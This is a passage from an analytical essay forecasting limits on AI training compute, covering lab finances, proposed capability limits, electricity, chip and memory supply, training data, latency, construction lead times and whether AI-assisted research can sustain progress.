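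The guarantees also concentrate the risk. Broadcom and Google have other income, but both profit from the AI boom, so a fall in demand for AI could reduce their earnings just as they had to cover their customers' missed payments. The economist Aleksandar Tomic, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warns that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a downturn among technology companies could spread through the economy.

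Anthropic's results also contain some warning signs. It went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it bought computing capacity at short notice. The company says such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI's compute budget for this year is also larger than its annualized revenue, which was just over $40 billion in August.

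You and Bye consider two explanations for this year's growth. Coding agents may have become good enough to be widely useful in late 2025, in which case revenue growth may slow once most potential customers have adopted them, as it did after the first rush to ChatGPT. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open another market, such as large software projects or office work outside programming. One year of sales isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

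A rough calculation shows how much revenue the spending needs. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the industry spent $1 trillion a year in the same proportions, it would eventually have to replace about $650 billion of equipment every year. The whole generative AI market takes in close to $200 billion a year, so it would have to more than triple to cover the equipment alone, before electricity, buildings, staff or profit. It would do so in about a year if it kept tripling annually, and in three years if it grew 50 percent a year. (Some of the equipment also earns money in other ways, for example by choosing advertisements.)

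Spending $1 trillion a year therefore looks defensible even if revenue growth slows a lot, because companies would not face the full replacement cost for several years. Tripling spending every year does not look defensible. The servers bought in a single year of $9.5 trillion spending would lose about $1 trillion of value annually, five times what all generative AI earns today. Revenue would also have to keep tripling, and You and Bye calculate that a naive extrapolation of that growth would match the whole world economy in about six years.

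The evidence for another year or two of rising capital expenditure is much stronger than the evidence for several years of tripling. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. This could be true of many projects even if AI revenue keeps growing, because the companies that build the capacity may not be the ones that earn the revenue.

### Deliberate limits

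The labs could also choose to slow down before they run out of money. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of its models' perplexity and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it rises and falls with loss. A week later, on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how smart AI may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

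Limits of this kind restrict what a model can do, and restrict compute only indirectly. If labs adopted a limit on loss, it would cap effective compute in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. With algorithms improving 3x per year, if a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP just reached the limit in 2026, a run in 2028 would reach it with only about 1e26 FLOP. Labs could still use as much compute as they liked for reinforcement learning.

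Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection among others on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

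Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading labs' models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. They might not, because labs under a cap would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

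A direct cap on training compute would also cover reinforcement learning, but it would not limit gains in algorithmic efficiency. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commenter from METR prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Under a fixed compute cap, algorithmic progress of 3x per year would raise effective compute ninefold in two years.

Anthropic has gone further by delaying a training run. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and moved the start of the company's next pretraining run from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A six-week delay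 is small compared with the trend, since at 5x growth per year it leaves training compute on any given date about 17 percent lower than it would have been.

Longer pauses would probably need an agreement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic appears unwilling to slow frontier development alone, and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. Restraint is also expensive because the labs have long contracts that require them to pay for compute whether or not they train with it. But they could use that compute to serve customers, so a limit on training would not waste all of it.

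| Measure | What it limits | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | How far AI may exceed human ability | Indirect; a limit on loss would cap pretraining only |
| Anthropic's delayed run | The start of one pretraining run | Direct, but for a short time |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The use of new models to develop later ones | None |
| Restrictions on building data centers | Construction of new capacity | Indirect; reduces compute for all uses |

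Restrictions on building data centers would take time to affect training runs. In three months, Colossus 2 could already complete a run about nine times the size of Grok 4's. But a run of 2e29 FLOP in the same time would need more than 40 times as much capacity, which labs can't reach without a great deal of new construction.

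## Power, chips, data and construction time

Besides money, the size of a training run is limited by electricity, chip production, training data and latency (delays that adding more chips doesn't remove). In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run these four limits would allow by 2030, and concluded that 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible. The largest runs at the time used around 5e25 FLOP, and growing 4x a year for six years would bring them to 2e29, so Epoch AI found no physical reason for the trend to break before 2030. It did not settle whether investors would pay for such a run.

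| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Delays typical of modern GPU clusters | 3e30 to 1e32 |

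Epoch AI expected power to bind first, followed by chips.

### Electricity

To estimate the power a 2e29 run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B. Each of its 16,000 H100s needed up to 1,700 watts, including a share of the networking and cooling, which comes to 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger but would use less power per operation. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

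5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts

The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average.

Epoch AI expected the capacity of US data centers to grow 15 percent a year, from about 40 gigawatts to 90. Ordinary internet and cloud services would use 60, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the most capacity might have a third of that and use 80 percent of its share, about 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

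AI capacity has grown faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts it at about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the country was already halfway to the level Epoch AI had expected for 2030.

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, estimates that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The power drawn by the largest runs has grown 2.2x per year, and the low end assumes this continues. The high end assumes 2.9x growth per year, because runs can't keep getting longer at the same rate and labs would need more chips at once to make up for it. The paper doesn't model power supply in detail, and Epoch AI cautions that this much power may not be available, especially at the high end.

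In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency says that grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data center capacity than the grids can now support, and they will not build all of it.

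Even this outlook includes enough power for a very large training run. Three quarters of the increase equals more than 40 gigawatts of continuous power, and a 6-gigawatt run would use about a seventh of that. Getting 6 gigawatts to one company, at a few locations, on time is harder.

Equipment has become a bigger obstacle since 2024. Epoch AI had assumed that developers could build gas plants in under two years and get transformers within two years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of an earlier IEA report, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Orders for turbines to power data centers rose 70 percent in 2025, according to *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* from Eco-Business. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, forecast that the United States would add less than 10 gigawatts of gas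 power a year in 2026 and 2027. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of generation at data centers, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction.

Cost is less of a problem than delay. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips, rising to 40 percent by 2030. The existing grid also has spare capacity, because utilities build it for a few hours of peak demand. A 2025 study by Norris and colleagues found that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers that agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. By December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

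The sites now in operation are well short of 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. These figures leave out cooling and other overhead, which add roughly 20 to 40 percent. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by mid-2028, but the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have only 2.3 gigawatts by then. Companies could still expand their plans. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, gives a similar forecast, with training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 gigawatts between 2029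 and 2031.

### Training across several sites

A lab that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Training processes the data in batches and updates the model's parameters after each one. Different sites can process different parts of a batch, so they need to exchange results only once per batch.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 gigawatts of data centers, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber and located near 23 existing gas plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States. With 2025 chips, the data centers could complete a training run of 5e28 FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. Each batch would take 4.8 seconds to process. Exchanging the results would take another 0.22 seconds, mostly because of the volume of data, so communication would lengthen the run by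 at most 5 percent. The network connecting the data centers would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building them.

Developers have tested parts of this. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Nobody has publicly reported a frontier run over distances like those in the example. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses, because linked sites need more complicated engineering, more permits and more connections that can fail. But with linked sites, a run could still go ahead if a utility refused to supply 5 gigawatts at one location.

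### Memory, packaging and the supply of chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. Mounting them together is called advanced packaging. In 2024 Epoch AI expected memory and packaging to limit production. It was less concerned about the processors, since making 2 million H100s took only about 5 percent of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow 30 to 100 percent a year and that new chips would get 44 percent faster each year. Together, those rates imply that the total computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9x and 2.9x per year.

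The rate measured since 2024, 2.5x, is in the upper half of that range, but memory has recently become scarcer. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that will probably last until at least the end of 2027. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, equipment makers are expanding existing factories modestly and planning few new ones because they worry about overbuilding.

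Epoch AI calculated that a 2e29 FLOP training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a lab has an eighth of the world's AI chips, close to OpenAI's share, and uses half of them for one run. Chipmakers would have to sell 320 million H100-equivalents in total before the lab had enough. They had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and, at 2.5x growth, will sell about 33 million more in 2026. The table shows when they would reach 320 million at different growth rates, and when the run would finish if installation takes six months and training takes nine.

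| Growth in yearly sales after 2026 | 320 million sold | Run finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 2x | Spring 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 1.5x | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 |

Current spending plans imply roughly 2x growth in 2027. If that rate continued, chip supply would allow a 2e29 FLOP training run by 2030, but with only a few months to spare.

The result also depends on how much of its compute a lab is willing to commit to a single run. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one run could use 26 percent of the world's AI chips. GPT-6 Astra, at 250,000 H100-equivalents, would have used less than 2 percent. Epoch AI's Josh You said in Transformer that tying up half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needs them to serve users and run experiments. If the lab in the example used an eighth of its chips instead of half, its run would reach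 only 5e28 FLOP.

### Human text and its substitutes

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A 2e29 FLOP run would then train a 40-trillion-parameter model on about 800 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Meta later used more than 30 trillion for Llama 4 Behemoth.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion unique tokens of text, though the figure could be as low as 100 trillion or, with private data, as high as 3,000 trillion. Training once on 500 trillion tokens would support a run of about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion, bringing the total just past what a 2e29 FLOP run needs. Developers can also train on the same data several times. But they discard most web text as low quality (about 85 percent in one well-known dataset), and it's unclear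 how much images and video help a model reason.

Newer model designs may need even more data. The model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example has 72 trillion parameters but uses only 4 trillion of them for each token. Its 5e28 FLOP training run takes 2,000 trillion tokens, four times the central estimate for all the text on the web. With the same compute, the Chinchilla rule would call for about 400 trillion tokens.

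Labs can get around a shortage of training data by having models write more of it. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with code that a computer can test. Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how much compute this would take. If a model uses ten times as much compute on each answer by reasoning step by step, its answers may be as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much compute. Generating a dataset this way would take about as much compute as training the next model on it, so the total would roughly double. That increase would be much smaller than for AlphaGo Zero, for which DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network itself. The main risk is that models trained too heavily on AI-written data stop improving or get worse.

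Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its 2024 ranges, but such data matters more now that developers do much of their training with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounted for 90 percent of the compute in a 2e29 FLOP run, the remaining training on text would need only about 260 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. A shortage of human text is therefore unlikely to stop labs from spending 2e29 FLOP on training. Because reinforcement learning is inefficient, however, labs could get less from that compute than past trends suggest.

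### The latency limit

With enough chips, a lab could do the arithmetic of any training run almost arbitrarily fast. Some steps still have to happen in order:

1. The model adjusts its parameters after each batch, so it can't start one batch until it finishes the last.
2. Each batch passes through the model's layers one at a time, forward to make predictions and then backward to work out corrections. A layer needs four matrix multiplications in each direction, or eight in total.
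3. On a server with eight linked chips, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds: 4.5 for the operation itself and 9.2 for the chips to share results. Eight multiplications take about 110 microseconds.

This gives a minimum training time:

training time = number of batches × number of layers × time per layer

Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the minimum training time rises with the size of the run. Epoch AI calculated that the largest possible run in nine months would use 6e31 FLOP to train a model with 700 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. With batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored batch size for GPT-4, this run would need about 230 million batches. Each batch could take only a tenth of a second, which is enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds per layer.

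On a real cluster, a run this large would spread each multiplication over many servers. Sending results between them would raise the time per layer to about 400 microseconds, which lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP.

Larger batches would raise the latency limit again because the model would need fewer of them, but beyond a certain size, adding more data to a batch hardly improves each adjustment to the model. The 2024 range of 3e30 to 1e32 assumes that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the model's size. Later research by Bergsma and colleagues, cited in the 10-gigawatt example, suggests that it grows with the square root of the amount of training data. For a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI extrapolates a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, 18 times the size assumed for GPT-4. Even the low end of the 2024 range is 15 times the size of a 2e29 run, so latency should not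 limit training runs this decade.

### Why longer runs stop helping

A lab can also do more training with the same chips by running them for longer, but only up to a point. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train but commits it to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

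length × g^(−length)

For a fixed hardware budget and end date, a training run's effective compute is highest when its length in years is 1 / ln(g), where g is the combined yearly improvement in algorithms and hardware price-performance. If algorithms improve 3x per year and price-performance improves 1.35x, g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

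| Length of run | Effective compute by the deadline, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A lab gains only 6 percent by training for almost nine months instead of six, so many labs may stop well before nine. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the best training length, which would be under six months at 6x per year. The calculation is simplified because it ignores that labs can add new chips partway through a run.

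If training time keeps growing at its recent rate of 1.4x per year, it will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of past growth in training compute. Without them, annual growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x, and going from 5e26 to 2e29 FLOP would take 4.7 years instead of 3.7. To avoid that slowdown, labs would have to add chips faster, which would require more power and money at any given time.

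### Lead times

In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that construction delays would slow growth before any of the physical limits did. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. As projects get bigger, each round takes longer.

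| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

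Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2x per year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would push that back to about 2035.

The argument applies to a lab's total compute more than to its largest run. Epoch AI noted that labs could keep increasing training compute 5x per year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute. It also doubted the size of the effect, since better tests might help investors predict a model's earnings before its release, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a determined government could speed up construction. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. The central estimate also varies within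 the article, from a year per tenfold increase in one place to eight months in another, and Epoch AI accepts that the true figure could be four months.

Builders have mostly been faster than the article assumed. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. It now projects that Meta's Hyperion data center will reach 1.6 gigawatts in 2028, whereas the article expected it to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. OpenAI's compute spending is also growing about 3x per year rather than 2.2x, so there is no sign yet of the predicted slowdown in investment.

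However, chip factories have the longest lead times in the table, and the industry is only now reaching that stage. Equipment for an upgrade takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. US chip factories have taken about two and a half years to build, not counting permits. Memory makers seem to be waiting for proof of lasting demand before they build new factories. If so, the delay the article described would appear in chip supply around the end of the decade rather than in data centers now.

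Epoch AI also expects a shorter lull, with no data center having much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects several very large sites to bring the record back to its trend around the start of 2028.

### Which limit binds first

The first limit on training compute will probably be how much computing power a lab can install and supply with electricity at one site, which would cap a run at about 5e28 FLOP in 2028. If Hyperion has 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, as projected, and runs at 40 percent of its rated speed for nine months, it could complete about 3.5e28 FLOP by that autumn with 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that with 8-bit. If training compute had kept growing 5x per year from Grok 4, the largest run would be about 9e28 FLOP by then, too large for one site. The same growth from Astra's 1e27 FLOP would give about 3e28, which would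 still fit.

A lab could train a larger model by linking sites, and the next limit would be the supply of chips. If that supply keeps growing at recent rates, a single training run could use about 2e29 FLOP in 2030, but only if the lab gave it half of its chips for nine months. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was the same.

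## What a slowdown, or a feedback from AI itself, would change

Slower compute growth would delay any system that needs a larger training run. It could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, and the compute requirement would then fall more slowly. AI could counteract this by earning money for more chips or by doing some of the research.

### How much a slowdown would delay longer tasks

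Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long a slowdown would delay improvements in AI's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and a tenfold increase in effective compute makes it about 2.8 times longer. Labs can raise effective compute with larger training runs or with better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute:

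rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much extra compute helps research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because they do get harder to find, algorithms improve at a steady rate only if E keeps growing. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute, then:

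growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of research compute

The 0.454 is their estimate of how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so 4x per year is twice as fast as 2x. Under the formula, if research compute grows 4x per year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025. At 2x per year it doubles every 14 months, and at 1.3x every three years.

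Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms but took different amounts of compute to train. On logarithmic scales, a straight line fits well over about four orders of magnitude, although the largest models fall somewhat below it. The researchers don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

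The projection of future compute is based on OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025 and the assumption that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate. It shows OpenAI's compute growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50 percent success | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50 percent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
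| Month-long tasks, 80 percent success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. The delays also depend on whether extra compute keeps helping as much as it has. If each increase helps less than the last, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. The model makes a much larger assumption that extra labor, human or AI, can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

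### A faster trend than the forecast assumed

The seven-month doubling time is now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated the pace of progress earlier in the year. In January she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already more than the old trend implied. By March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from five hours for the model released two and a half months before it (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

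METR's latest figure is 27 hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months, models would reach tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) around September 2027. Even at the old rate, they would get there in spring 2028, because they are already ahead of that trend. Both dates come before most of the slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute, so the four-year delay would mostly disappear. At the faster rate, models would reach year-long tasks (about 2,000 hours) in fall 2028, and a slowdown would mainly delay milestones beyond that.

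These dates are rough. METR's new figure comes from different tasks than the old trend, and METR (2026) warned in January that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. By then, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

The faster trend is also a problem for the model. Under its formula, a doubling time of 3.6 months requires research compute to grow about 14x per year. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x per year in 2024 and 2025, so something else must have contributed, probably the reinforcement learning and the extra computation per answer that came with reasoning models. On most of its measures, Epoch AI found a speedup around the time these models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

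If these methods gave a one-time boost, time horizons should eventually return to a slower trend tied to compute. If they permanently raised what labs get from each unit of compute, a slowdown would still halve the rate of progress, but from a faster starting rate, so a doubling time of about seven months would count as slow.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on growing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would slow effective compute both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow if growth in training compute slowed, starting from recent rates of 5x per year for training compute and 3x per year for algorithmic efficiency.

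| Growth of training compute | Effective compute, if algorithms still improve 3x per year | Effective compute, if algorithmic progress slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5x per year | 15x per year | 15x per year |
| 2.5x per year | 7.5x per year | 4.7x per year |
| 1.3x per year | 3.9x per year | 1.6x per year |

In the bottom row, the next tenfold increase in effective compute takes 1.7 years if algorithms keep improving at their old rate, and more than five years if they don't. The assumption about algorithmic progress therefore matters about as much as the size of the slowdown.

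Labs use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, which suggests that experiments matter. But we can't tell from past growth how much algorithmic progress would slow without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading labs grew 2x to 3x per year while the world's compute stock grew about 3.3x. Because both grew together, it is hard to tell which drove progress. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

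The best evidence that progress can speed up without faster compute growth comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal test results, compute and staffing data, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

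The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the test scores, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Davidson, who also wrote the 2021 report on semi-informative priors, thinks this result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since extra AI labor roughly doubled the pace. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he says that a bottleneck could still appear later, and that he always found this version more plausible. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4x per year during the period METR studied, so the result shows that AI labor helps a lab whose compute is growing quickly, but not how much it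 would help if that growth had nearly stopped.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A compute slowdown could also hold back algorithms that work much better in large training runs than in small ones, which the research organization Forethought calls scale-dependent. Much of the evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Forethought reviews in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

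Some algorithmic improvements save more compute at larger scales. The older LSTM design needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach the same performance at 1e15 FLOP. It needed 28 times as much at 1e17 FLOP, and an estimated 91 times as much at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data made almost no difference at 1e20 FLOP, but it cuts the compute needed for the largest runs by a factor of ten or more.

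Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for training runs that grew as actual runs did, or 3.5x per year. For a run fixed at 1e18 FLOP, the improvement was only 155-fold, or 1.9x per year, and most of that came from the Transformer.

This is good evidence that past algorithmic progress relied on growing compute, at least for text prediction. It is weaker evidence about a slowdown today, because a run of 1e18 FLOP is about a billion times smaller than the largest current runs, and researchers may still have many improvements to find at the scale they have already reached. Forethought notes that a larger scale could make a new set of useful algorithms available, so past progress at small scale may be a poor guide in either direction. Nobody has measured scale dependence as clearly for reinforcement learning, but Forethought thinks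 it is likely there too, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from its successes.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much algorithmic gains that appear only at larger scale should change forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, his term for self-sustaining AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. His answer depends on how companies measure algorithmic progress. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 1e26 FLOP, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But part of this gain may appear only at the larger scale. To exclude that part, the company should train a 1e25 FLOP model with the new algorithms and estimate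 how much compute the old ones would need to match it. If they would need 2.5e25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow only a few times larger in that time, so he concludes that scale dependence inflates the companies' estimates only slightly. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, and he asks them to publish the data. Comparing today's algorithms with those of 2017 requires a much larger correction, because compute has grown so much since then.

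Davidson's argument is convincing for the first year or so of a slowdown, when researchers could still look for improvements that work at the current scale. It is weaker for a slowdown that lasts a decade, because researchers couldn't benefit from any algorithms that help only at larger scales. Davidson himself wrote two weeks earlier that progress might be much slower in that case. Algorithmic progress therefore seems likely to slow somewhat, but probably later than compute growth and by a smaller proportion.

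### Revenue that pays for more chips

More compute makes models more capable, more capable models earn more, and labs spend the revenue on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe loops like this one with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. If 10 percent more compute brings in 10 percent more revenue, reinvested revenue can keep compute growing at a steady rate. Growth slows if the revenue gain is smaller and accelerates if it is larger.

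The loop clearly exists at the scale of a single company. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026, faster than the leading labs' spending on compute. This growth rate overstates the loop's strength, because better algorithms and new products also raised revenue. Anthropic's growth has slowed since. Labs also pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn.

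The loop is still very weak on the scale of the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Labs can keep growing for a while by taking business from other companies, but spending could approach several percent of world output only if AI made the economy much larger.

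### AI that speeds up research

For AI research to feed on itself without more chips, each improvement in AI has to increase research effort by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three elasticities:

(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

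With capability measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grow 3x per year, the condition holds if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Over that period, the speedup its engineers reported from using AI rose to about 4x, or 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a speedup of about 10x, and even the reported 4x is probably an overestimate.

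This result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The table repeats the calculation with two other rates, keeping everything else the same.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | Text prediction with runs fixed at 1e18 FLOP | 27 percent |
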